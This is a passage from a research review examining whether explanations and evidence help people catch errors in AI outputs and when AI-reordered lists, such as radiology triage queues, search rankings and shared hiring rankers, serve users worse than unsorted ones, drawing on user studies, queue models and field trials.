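A system can show the evidence behind its output or explain why it is unsure, instead of arguing for the output. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this on fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could then use the model's verdict or choose to do more research.

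One group read an explanation of why the model had reached its verdict. Another read about which parts of the evidence made the model more or less certain. A third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
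| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Much as in the caseworker example, people who read reasons for the verdict used both right and wrong verdicts a little more often, and people who read reasons for uncertainty used both a little less. These differences may be due to chance, and the researchers planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, not a small one. Some participants also found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

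The percentages did affect people, who used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was as likely to be wrong at high certainty as at low, so paying attention to the percentages could not help anyone. A certainty figure that tracked accuracy might help.

Participants used the evidence most, reporting that they relied on it in 68% of decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence enabled people to judge the verdicts well. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that people value evidence. It had no group without access, so it does not show whether evidence helps people catch errors.

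How evidence appears on the screen probably has a large effect on whether people check it. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own study, the documents opened in the same window, and all but three participants looked at some of them. A caseworker might check a sentence from a tenant's letter if it appeared beside the tenant's name, but not if she had to find the letter in another system. People can also misjudge the evidence they read. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability.

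Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compares explanations of the verdict with explanations of uncertainty. Its user study reprints this experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

### How closely people read explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats and found that many participants had hardly read the explanations. They analysed results from 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came either without an explanation or with one in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

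The researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who took this test missed it. The researchers later decided that they had hidden it too well. It was also in an easy task where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But people often spent little time on the other tasks too. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and they made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them.

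Skipping the explanation saves time when the person and the AI are both right. If both have made the same mistake, the explanation may be the only warning, but people are least likely to read it then.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right (52% under-reliance) and 34% of the time if it was wrong (34% over-reliance). Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched to 77% of right suggestions and 73% of wrong ones, compared with 51% and 37% for people with experience who saw the same texts. The researchers did not plan these subgroup comparisons in advance or test them for significance, so they are only suggestive.

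Participants' overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by always accepting its answer.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring its effect on what they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. Explanations did not increase the influence of the AI's advice, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no correlation with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians found AI support with explanations useful for diagnosing genetic syndromes, but it had little effect on their overall performance.

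### Arguments against the output

Srinivasan and Thomason tried giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When trust was above 8, showing one or two reasons against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. When trust was below 5, showing reasons for the answer reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Reasons against the answer helped less when people saw them every time, and always showing reasons for it made the doctors less accurate.

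This is the best evidence here that explanations can reduce both kinds of error, but the method would be hard to use in a caseworker's office. Participants learned the right answer within seconds, while a caseworker may never learn that an unread file was urgent. The method also needs regular trust ratings, because the researchers could not estimate trust well enough from behaviour alone. Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test, making highly trusting participants wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, even though it gave them no new information.

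Giving people arguments on both sides can also fail. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people two explanations of whether a claim was true, one about its wording and the other about its social context, such as the speaker's record. In the first experiment, participants found conflicting explanations more useful than a single explanation, but were no more accurate than people who had none. In a second experiment with 231 people, those who saw conflicting explanations were right 22–35% of the time, compared with 48% on COVID-19 claims and 56% on political claims for the groups without explanations. The researchers did not test these differences for significance.

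Counterfactual explanations may appeal to courts and to the people being ranked, but the evidence on them here is mostly about which explanations people prefer. In an experiment described in the review of medical imaging, 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals above two attribution methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction, though greater trust is a benefit only if the model is trustworthy.

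### From single answers to ranked lists

In one of the formats that Spitzer and colleagues tested, GPT-4 ranked five possible diagnoses by likelihood and briefly justified each, so radiologists could compare the first with the others. Doctors already use lists like this to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. But the radiologists who saw the list were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and the difference was not significant.

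They also seem to have relied heavily on the top of the list. They gave a wrong first diagnosis as their own answer 63–80% of the time, compared with 25–31% for a wrong plain answer. But these percentages are based on few patients. The model's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format and its plain answer was wrong for five, and the seven may have been harder to diagnose than the five. For three of the seven, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

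In *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018), ter Hoeve, Odijk and colleagues tested explanations of a much longer ranking during normal use of Blendle, a news service that picks articles for each user. They developed LISTEN, which changes an article's features one at a time and measures how much the list changes. It then explains the article's place by the features that affect the order most. LISTEN took about 30 seconds per article, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it in about a millisecond.

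For two weeks, half of the users with a personal selection could see these reasons. The other half could see Blendle's existing reasons, which came from simple rules. For example, a long article might come with a note that the user seemed to like long reads, whether or not length had affected the ranking. The researchers found no significant difference in how many articles people read. Users opened an article within two minutes of seeing 11.6% of the reasons in the first group and 12.1% in the second.

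This was a good result for ter Hoeve and colleagues, who wanted accurate reasons that would not put people off reading. It is less reassuring for anyone who hopes users will notice false explanations. But users viewed the reasons only about 3.5 times for every 100 articles they read. The published comparison also has no group without reasons, and nobody asked users to look for mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people find them.

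LISTEN's reasons would not have helped much with that task anyway. To avoid confusing people, LISTEN showed only the features that had moved an article up, so its reasons did not explain why an article was ranked low or left out of the selection.

Most of these experiments showed people one case at a time, so applying their results to rankings is an inference. A better test would put an item in the wrong place in a ranked list, give explanations to only some readers, and count how many in each group found the error. None of the experiments above did this. The RankSHAP user study came closer than most, but its participants used explanations to reconstruct an order, not to judge whether it was right. Explanations of why one item is above another, such as ShaRP's pairwise ones, would be good to test this way.

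The inference is fairly safe for the top of a list, because people who skim the explanation of a single prediction are unlikely to study 40 closely. It is much weaker for the lower part. In the experiments on single cases, participants had to answer every question, so they at least saw each wrong output. The caseworker never opens the last 160 files, so an explanation attached to the file in 150th place cannot alert her to a mistake unless something else makes her look there.

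## Mathematical models of when a reordered list is worse than an unsorted one

Explanations can't help with files that the caseworker never opens, so the order itself has to put the urgent files among those she does open. Mathematical models can show under what conditions a reordered list does this worse than an unsorted one, and by how much, but not how often those conditions occur in real offices and hospitals.

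### How far the reader gets

In a shuffled list, the expected recall is simply the share of the list that the reader gets through:

expected recall at depth k = k / N

N is the number of files. The caseworker has 200, so a ranking that puts fewer than 4 of the 20 urgent files in the first 40 is worse than a random order.

A much better ranking can also lose if it changes how far she reads. Suppose it puts 16 urgent files in the first 40, and the caseworker stops there because the files no longer look urgent. If she would otherwise have read 170 shuffled files, she would have found 17 on average. The ranked list finds fewer urgent files whenever

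recall at depth k₁ < k₀ / N

where k₁ is how far she reads the ranked list and k₀ is how far she would have read the unsorted one. With a recall of 80%, the break-even point is 160 files. The ranking also saves her the time it takes to read at least 120 files, and her manager may well think that this is worth missing an urgent file or two. But the manager should know that this is the trade.

Some readers have to find every urgent file. In a shuffled list of N files, m of them urgent, the last urgent file is at position m(N + 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 191 here. A ranking does worse than the average shuffle on this measure only if it puts an urgent file in 192nd place or lower, which takes just one confident mistake.

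A shuffled list also lets the reader estimate how many urgent files she has not read. If 4 of the first 40 files are urgent, probably about 16 of the other 160 are too. If 16 of the first 40 files in a ranked list are urgent, the other 160 could include 4 more or 30 more, and she can't tell which without sampling them.

### Waiting times when the reader finishes the list

Radiologists eventually read every scan, so the reading order affects how long each patient waits. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) calculated these waits for software that moves scans it flags as suspicious to the front. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

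The simplest model has one radiologist and the same average reading time for every kind of scan. Scans arrive at random times. When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist puts aside any unflagged scan being read and returns to it later.

Let T be the average reading time and ρ the load, meaning the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is

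W = T × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 10-minute readings and a load of 80%, this is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

Flagged scans never wait for unflagged ones, so they form a short queue of their own. If the software flags a share f of all scans, flagged scans wait

W₊ = T × fρ / (1 − fρ)

Moving scans around doesn't make the radiologist any faster. The average number of scans in the queue stays the same, and so does the average wait over all patients:

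f × W₊ + (1 − f) × W₋ = W

This gives W₋, the average wait for an unflagged scan. Now take any group of patients, and let g be the share of their scans that the software flags. Their average wait is g × W₊ + (1 − g) × W₋, so compared with the unsorted list they save

W − W(group) = (g − f) × (W₋ − W₊)

Unflagged scans wait longer than flagged ones, so the second bracket is always positive. A group therefore gains only if the software flags a larger share of its scans than of all scans in the list.

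Suppose 10% of patients have the disease that the software looks for. The software flags 90% of them (a sensitivity of 0.9) and leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged (a specificity of 0.9). It then flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of all scans, and half of the flags are false alarms. Some patients without the disease have a different urgent condition, and the software flags their scans only by accident, 10% of the time.

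| Patients | Share flagged | Average wait, unsorted (minutes) | Average wait, flagged scans first (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 18% | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged | 100% | 40 | 1.7 |
| Not flagged | 0% | 40 | 48.4 |
| With the target disease | 90% | 40 | 6.4 |
| With another urgent condition | 10% | 40 | 43.7 |

Patients with the target disease wait 33.6 minutes less on average with the software. But it does not flag one in ten of them, and those patients wait 48.4 minutes, longer than they would without it. Patients with the other urgent condition wait 3.7 minutes longer.

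The benefit seems to outweigh the harm overall. If 5% of patients have the other condition, each minute of delay would have to harm them about 18 times as much as it harms patients with the target disease to cancel the benefit. In this model, a single reasonably accurate device rarely does more harm than good in total, but the patients it misses are worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

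All of this matters more in a busy hospital:

| Load | Unsorted | Target disease | Target disease, missed by the software | Another urgent condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| 80% | 40 | 6.4 | 48.4 | 43.7 |
| 95% | 190 | 25 | 231 | 208 |

Thompson and colleagues likewise conclude that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed clinics. For software with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity, the text of their paper gives a saving of about an hour at 80% load. That must be a mistake, since patients at that load wait only 40 minutes without the software. The formula and a caption in the same paper both give a saving of 36 minutes.

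The results depend on two assumptions that a hospital can check. One is that the radiologist stops reading her current scan when a flagged one arrives. If she finishes the current scan first, flagged scans wait 9.3 minutes, unflagged scans 46.7, and patients with the target disease 13.1. This shrinks every gain and loss by a fifth but doesn't change which groups gain or lose.

The other assumption is that all scans take equally long to read. If two scans are waiting, and one takes 5 minutes to read and the other 15, the average wait is 2.5 minutes with the short one first and 7.5 minutes with the long one first. Software can therefore make the average wait longer than in an unsorted list by moving slow cases to the front, or shorter by moving quick cases forward.

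### Several devices, and the condition without one

By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 of these devices, and hospitals increasingly run several at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to cover this. Its main example is a queue of brain scans with three urgent conditions: a blocked large artery, a subdural haemorrhage and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (the last two are kinds of bleeding in the skull). One device looks for the blocked artery and another for the subdural haemorrhage. No device looks for the subarachnoid haemorrhage, although the researchers assumed it was more urgent than the subdural kind.

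Patients with the first two conditions saved time, but those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited longer. With the researchers' settings, which include 30-minute readings and a load of 80%, the two devices together flag about 23% of scans but only about 7% of subarachnoid haemorrhages. By the formula above, patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 144 minutes instead of 120, while patients with the other two conditions wait less than 20 minutes.

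The hospital can treat all flags alike or read the flags for the most urgent disease first. This choice made almost no difference to patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, because it only changed the order of the people already ahead of them.

The extended model also produced two less obvious results:

- A less accurate device can help the condition that has none. As the subdural device gave more false alarms, it flagged more subarachnoid haemorrhages by accident, and eventually those patients saved time. The benefit for patients with a subdural haemorrhage shrank.
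- A device can leave its own target disease worse off if the hospital sets it too cautiously. When the artery device flagged almost nothing, patients with a blocked artery waited longer than in an unsorted list, because scans flagged by the subdural device went ahead of them.

Adding a device therefore affects patients whom its own evaluation would usually leave out. Mastrianni and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, but had no hospital data to confirm the multi-device results. They report that earlier work validated the single-device software on real-world data.

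### A limit on the longest wait

The average waiting time doesn't show how long patients at the back of the queue wait. In *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival times, reporting times and disease rates from a German university hospital. The software looked for eight findings, the most urgent being a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and sorted the X-rays by the most urgent finding it detected in each.

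The researchers also tested a maximum-wait rule, which moves any X-ray to the front once it has waited for a set time. The table gives the time from X-ray to finished report, in minutes:

| Order | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| Sorted, 5% false alarms for each finding | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
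| Sorted, 5% missed for each finding | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| Sorted, 5% false alarms, maximum-wait rule | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Sorted by software that makes no mistakes | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

Sorting more than halved the average time for a pneumothorax but increased the maximum by almost five hours. The rule removed about two thirds of that increase and added only 3 minutes to the average.

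Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that the rule keeps the longest time about as short as in order of arrival. Their own figures don't quite support this. The longest time for a pneumothorax was still 89 minutes above the unsorted one. For congestion, another of the findings, it went from 916 minutes unsorted to 2,018 sorted and 1,357 with the rule. (The longest time belongs to one patient out of tens of thousands, so chance affects it a good deal.)

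Missing fewer cases did not shorten the longest time. To miss only 5% of pneumothoraxes instead of 18%, the software had to raise its false alarms from 5% to 20%, and every false alarm puts another X-ray ahead of the patients it still misses. In the queue formula, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8 likewise increase a missed patient's wait in the earlier example from 48 minutes to 54. Making the software more sensitive reduces the number of missed patients but can make the remaining ones wait longer, so a hospital that wants to protect them also needs something like the maximum-wait rule.

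### A ranker with another aim

A ranker can be accurate and still unhelpful if it predicts something other than what the reader wants. Suppose the caseworker's office has a target for closing cases, and its ranker puts the files that staff can close fastest at the top. Half of the 200 files are simple and half are complicated. Urgent files tend to be complicated, so only 4 of the 20 are simple.

If the ranker recognises simple files perfectly, the first 40 files are all simple, and on average 1.6 of them are urgent. If it makes mistakes and only 28 of the first 40 are simple, the caseworker finds about 3 urgent files. If the files are shuffled instead, she finds 4. She therefore finds fewer urgent files as the ranker gets better at recognising simple ones, so a vendor's accuracy figure shouldn't reassure her until she knows what it measures.

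More often, the two aims overlap in part. Search engines rank partly by popularity because they can't measure quality directly. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) model a page's popularity as

popularity = awareness × quality

where awareness is the share of users who have ever visited the page and quality is how much an average user would like it. An excellent new page has no visitors yet, so its popularity is zero.

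A page's position in the results then makes this worse. Based on logs from AltaVista, an early search engine, the researchers assume that a page's visits are inversely proportional to its rank to the power of 3/2, so the first result gets 1,000 times as many visits as the hundredth. Their standard example has 10,000 pages and 1,000 visits a day. The last-ranked page would get about one visit every seven years, but pages last only 1.5 years on average. In random order, every page would get a visit about every ten days.

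Random order would give good new pages a chance, but users would mostly see mediocre ones. In the simulations, a mixture of random and popularity order gave the best results. Pandey and colleagues recommend filling about 10% of places with randomly chosen pages that nobody has visited, and ranking the rest by popularity.

They also ran a live test in which 962 volunteers rated jokes over 45 days. The site ranked jokes strictly by popularity for one group and inserted new jokes just below 20th place for the other. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group. The test shows that a strict popularity ranking did worse than one with new jokes inserted, but not that it did worse than an unsorted list, since neither group saw one.

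### Early votes that lock in a worse item

Popularity can also settle on the wrong item permanently. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. They describe the chance that someone picks the answer in first place as

P(first) = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

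Here r is the share of people who choose at random, p is the share of the rest who take the first answer whatever it is, and s is the chance that someone who compares the answers prefers the first. p rose from about 0.05 without a label to 0.21 when the page described the first answer as the most popular.

Now suppose a site puts the answer with the most votes first. For the better answer to climb from second place, it has to win more than half of the votes while it is there. This requires

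s > 1 / (2 × (1 − p))

where s is now the better answer's share of unbiased choices. With p = 0.2, the better answer must win at least 62.5% of them to be sure of ending up on top.

If the better answer would otherwise win 60% of the votes, and 9% of people choose at random, it gets 48.2% when listed second and 66.4% when listed first. Whichever answer gets ahead early therefore tends to stay ahead, and in the simulations its lead could last for 20,000 votes. Sometimes the two answers were close in quality and the worse one started with a few extra votes, perhaps because somebody posted it first. In those cases the worse answer usually finished on top, while a coin toss would have put it there only half the time.

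Shuffling the answers solves this problem. If each visitor sees the two answers in random order, the better one gets 57.3% of the votes. The site can then sort by votes, because they now indicate which answer is better. Burghardt and colleagues suggest ranking items randomly until they have enough votes.

They also propose correcting the votes for position. The formula implies that an answer with 51.8% of the votes while in first place would win only 40% of unbiased choices, so the site should move it down. The correction requires a reasonable estimate of p, and they tested it only with pairs of answers.

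Ranking by clicks can also favour a whole class of items. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) considers 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning news sources. Suppose 40 readers want left-leaning news, 40 want right-leaning news and 20 don't mind. The readers who want left-leaning news give each left-leaning source about 13 clicks, while those who want right-leaning news give each right-leaning source about 2. The left-leaning sources rise to the top, and the readers who don't mind then click on them too. Without the effect of position, each side would get half the clicks in this model, however many sources it had, but ranking by clicks gives more than half to the side with fewer sources. A place at the top of this list is therefore not a sign of quality, or of what most people believe.

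### When everyone follows the same accurate ranking

A ranking can be entirely correct and still hurt the people who use it if they all act on it at once. In *Good Rankings Are Bad*, Bouton and Kirchsteiger (2015) study consumers who choose between two goods of unknown quality, with or without a reliable ranking. They find that the ranking can leave every consumer worse off, for reasons that depend on whether prices can change.

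If prices are fixed, scarcity is one reason a reordered list can be worse than an unsorted one. Suppose two university courses in different cities have 100 places each, and 200 students want a place. The better course is worth 10 to a student and the other 5, but nobody knows which is which. Half of the students prefer one city and half prefer the other, and getting the city they prefer is worth another 4.

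Without a ranking, each student chooses their preferred city and gets in. They can expect 7.5 from the course and 4 from the city, or 11.5 in total. Once a ranking shows which course is better, everyone applies for it, since 10 is more than 5 + 4, and the university has to draw lots. Each student then has an even chance of either course and an even chance of their preferred city, so the expected total falls to 7.5 + 2 = 9.5. Students are worse off because the ranking adds no places on the better course and stops them from sorting themselves by city.

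If prices can change, the seller at the top of the ranking can charge more. Suppose two kettles each cost £10 to make, and one is worth £40 to a buyer and the other £20. Buyers who can't tell them apart value either at £30, so the sellers compete until the price is £10 and each buyer is £20 better off. After a ranking, the seller of the better kettle can charge nearly £30 before anyone switches to the worse one at £10, which leaves each buyer only about £10 better off. Everyone now gets the better kettle, so the ranking creates £10 of value per sale, but the seller's profit per sale rises by nearly £20.

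Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a market with two competing sellers. In their model, consumers do best when nobody discloses which product is better, because the benefit of lower prices always outweighs the harm from some people choosing badly.

These results apply best to rankings of schools, hotels and products. They do not carry over to most of the lists discussed so far, because caseworkers don't compete with each other for urgent files and scans have no price. The Conversation's *Consumers love rankings*, a general-audience summary of Bouton and Kirchsteiger's work, notes that the harm is most likely when consumers care a lot about quality, which is also when they most want a ranking.

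Employers can have a related problem when they share a good but imperfect ranker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns in random order, each hiring its favourite remaining candidate. A firm can use its own private judgement or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to every firm.

In a simple example, there are two firms and three candidates, one outstanding and two average. The vendor's ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. A firm's own judgement puts that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The vendor's ranking is therefore better at placing the outstanding candidate both first and in the top two.

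If both firms buy the ranking, they hire its top two candidates, and one firm gets the outstanding candidate 85% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the first firm to choose succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the second firm makes its own assessment of the remaining candidates and succeeds 70% of the time. Together they find the outstanding candidate in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of cases. Using their own judgement is less accurate than using the ranking, but it does better here because the two firms make different mistakes.

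Yet each firm has a reason to buy the ranking. This is a firm's own chance of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| | The other firm uses its own judgement | The other firm buys the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses its own judgement | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm buys the ranking | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Buying is better whatever the other firm does, so both buy, and both end up with 42.5% instead of 44%. A firm that tested the ranking against its own past choices would correctly find that the ranking was more accurate, and it would never notice the loss. (Both methods beat a random order, in which the two firms would hire the outstanding candidate 67% of the time. The harm here is relative to independent judgement, not to a shuffle.)

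The loss in this example is small, and later work suggests this may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in this kind of hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms take account of each other, for example by not all interviewing the same top candidates.

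Total welfare doesn't measure how jobs are distributed among applicants. If five employers each independently choose a fifth of all applicants to interview, an average applicant has a 67% chance of at least one interview. If all five use the same ranking and interview the same fifth, the chance is 20%, and the other 80% get five rejections that all result from one decision.

### Information in the old order

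Few offices shuffle their files, and sorting by score throws away whatever information the old order carried.

Suppose 12 of the 20 urgent files are urgent because a court hearing is close, and the other 8 because of something in the text, such as a threat of violence. The office already sorts by hearing date, so the first 40 files include all 12 with a close hearing and, by chance, about one of the other 8, for a total of about 13. A new ranker uses only the text. Its first 40 files include 7 of the 8 files that are urgent because of their text and about 2 of the 12 with a close hearing, for a total of about 9. That is more than twice as many as a shuffle would give, but fewer than the office's existing order gives.

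The best solution is to use both the hearing dates and the ranker. If the caseworker first reads the 12 files with a hearing soon, then follows the ranker's order for the other 28, she could find 19 of the 20, provided the ranker puts the 7 threatening files near the top of its list.

The triage models preserve some of the arrival order, because the radiologist still reads the oldest scan first within the flagged and unflagged groups. The maximum-wait rule restores a little more. A ranker that gives every item its own score preserves none of it unless the operator includes waiting time in the score.

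### What a user would need to know

| The reordered list is worse when | What the user would need to know |
| --- | --- |
| It puts fewer relevant items in the part people read than a shuffle would | The number of relevant items in the part they read, and an estimate for the rest |
| It finds most relevant items early, but readers stop too soon | How far readers got with each order, and the recall at the new stopping point |
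| The software flags a group less often than it flags the whole list | The flagging rate for that group and for everyone, and the load if the user wants the delay in minutes |
| Urgent items that the software misses wait too long | The longest waits for urgent items under each order |
| Items that take longer to deal with move to the front | The average handling time for flagged and unflagged items |
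| The ranker pursues another aim | What the ranker predicts, and how often its top items meet the reader's own aim |
| Early votes or clicks keep a worse item on top | The share of people who choose the first item regardless of quality, and the votes each item gets in random order |
| Too many people follow an accurate ranking of scarce goods | The number of places and the number of people who see the ranking |
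| Sellers raise prices after a good ranking | Prices before and after publication |
| Many organisations share one ranker | How many use it, and how often their own judgements would fail on the same people |
| The old order carried information | The recall of the old order at the same depth |

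## Field comparisons of ranked and unsorted lists

Hospitals, travel sites and social networks have all tested both ranked and unsorted lists on real users. The results can confirm or contradict the models, but each comparison covers only the outcomes somebody measured and the particular order that the ranking replaced.

### Chest X-rays, with the ranking on or off

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether reading suspicious chest X-rays first would speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested at five English hospital trusts. Software examined every X-ray for abnormalities. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to the suspicious ones so they could read those first. On the other days, the X-rays stayed in the hospital's usual order.

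Staff could see the software's findings on both kinds of day, so the trial measured the effect of the order, not the effect of the software's advice. The usual order was already partly sorted, because the radiographers who took the X-rays could flag a worrying one on any day.

| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | Suspicious X-rays first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
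| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. (A CT scan is the more detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray. The 53-day figure includes many scans that had nothing to do with the X-ray, which is why it is longer than the time to diagnosis.)

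The median report came 13 hours sooner, but diagnosis took about 46 days, so even the full saving would have shortened that time by only about 1%. The trial could not have detected such a small change. The researchers planned it to detect a reduction of 10 days, and the 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis ran from 17% shorter to 16% longer. They write that the trial showed "conclusively" that the ranking had no impact, but it is safer to conclude that the ranking had no large impact.

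Any time saved on the X-ray report was probably lost in the wait for a CT scan. In April 2025, the median wait in England was 2 days for a report on this kind of X-ray and 15 days for a chest CT, so an earlier report mostly let patients join the longer queue earlier. Hospitals carried out 88 same-day CT scans with the ranking on and 84 with it off. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. Queue models of triage software cover only the wait up to the report, and by that measure the software succeeded.

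Members of the same team had earlier cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 in a small trial with 49 cancers. In that trial, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day, which removed the queues for reports and scans rather than reordering a queue.

The 13 hours may also overstate how much waiting the ranking saved. Suppose three patients wait 40, 47 and 54 hours in the usual order, and 10, 34 and 97 hours after somebody reorders the list. The median falls from 47 hours to 34, but the average is still 47. The trial's main results are medians and geometric means. Both can fall when the same total waiting time becomes more unequal, so they don't show whether some patients waited longer for their report.

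The software found nothing abnormal in 55 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. These patients had the most to lose, because the queue model predicts that they wait longer when flagged X-rays go first. The trial doesn't show whether they waited longer, because the researchers reported their times for days with and without this prioritization combined.

Moving an X-ray up the list achieves little if the reader then dismisses it. For another 53 patients with lung cancer, the software flagged the X-ray but the reader reported it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal.

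### Radiology studies that found a benefit

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect on speed. Eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again with the most urgent first, using software that helped write the reports. The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

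The new order can explain only a little of this. Normal X-rays had the lowest priority in the second session, yet their average time fell by 89%, from 826 minutes to 88. The average for the 28 critical X-rays fell from 711 minutes to 42. The average for all X-rays in the second session was 82 minutes, so the order accounts for perhaps 40 of the 670 minutes saved on the critical ones.

The report-writing software explains part of the rest, since the median time spent on each X-ray fell from 2 minutes to about 30 seconds. But reading 130 X-rays at 2 minutes each takes less than five hours, and 876 minutes is nearly fifteen hours. Much of the gap probably comes from how the study measured time. It counted from the start of the session, and the first session used the hospital's live list, so an X-ray taken ten hours into the session could count as having waited ten hours. The second session used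 a saved set of X-rays. Sridharan and colleagues warn that their figures are not the same as patients' waiting times, and they did not measure what happened to the patients.

The evidence of a benefit is better in stroke care, where doctors can start treatment as soon as they know about a blocked artery. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) reports a trial of software that looks for these blockages in brain scans and alerts doctors by phone. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on at different, randomly assigned times. Once it was on, the time from arrival to treatment fell by about 11 minutes. The trial found no clear difference in how many patients could later live independently, but it was too small to rule one out.

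Woznitza and colleagues also describe two before-and-after studies of lung patients. In one, the time from X-ray to CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6. In the other, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. Both services reorganised other parts of the pathway at the same time, and the second added a radiologist, so the studies can't show what the software contributed.

### Hotels in random order

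Unlike a hospital, the travel site Expedia could show some customers a randomly ordered list. It later released data on 166,039 searches from November 2012 to June 2013. About 30% of them listed the available hotels in random order, and the rest used the order produced by Expedia's ranker.

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used the random lists to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. Position affected which hotels people clicked on, but once someone had opened a hotel's page, position had no further effect on whether they booked it. Ursu estimated the average position effect at $1.92, lower than estimates from lists without random variation.

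In the working paper *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2021, revised March 2026), Greminger found that a hotel's position affects its total bookings. Moving a hotel from the middle of a random list to the top raised its chance of a booking by about 0.10 percentage points, from an average of 0.27%.

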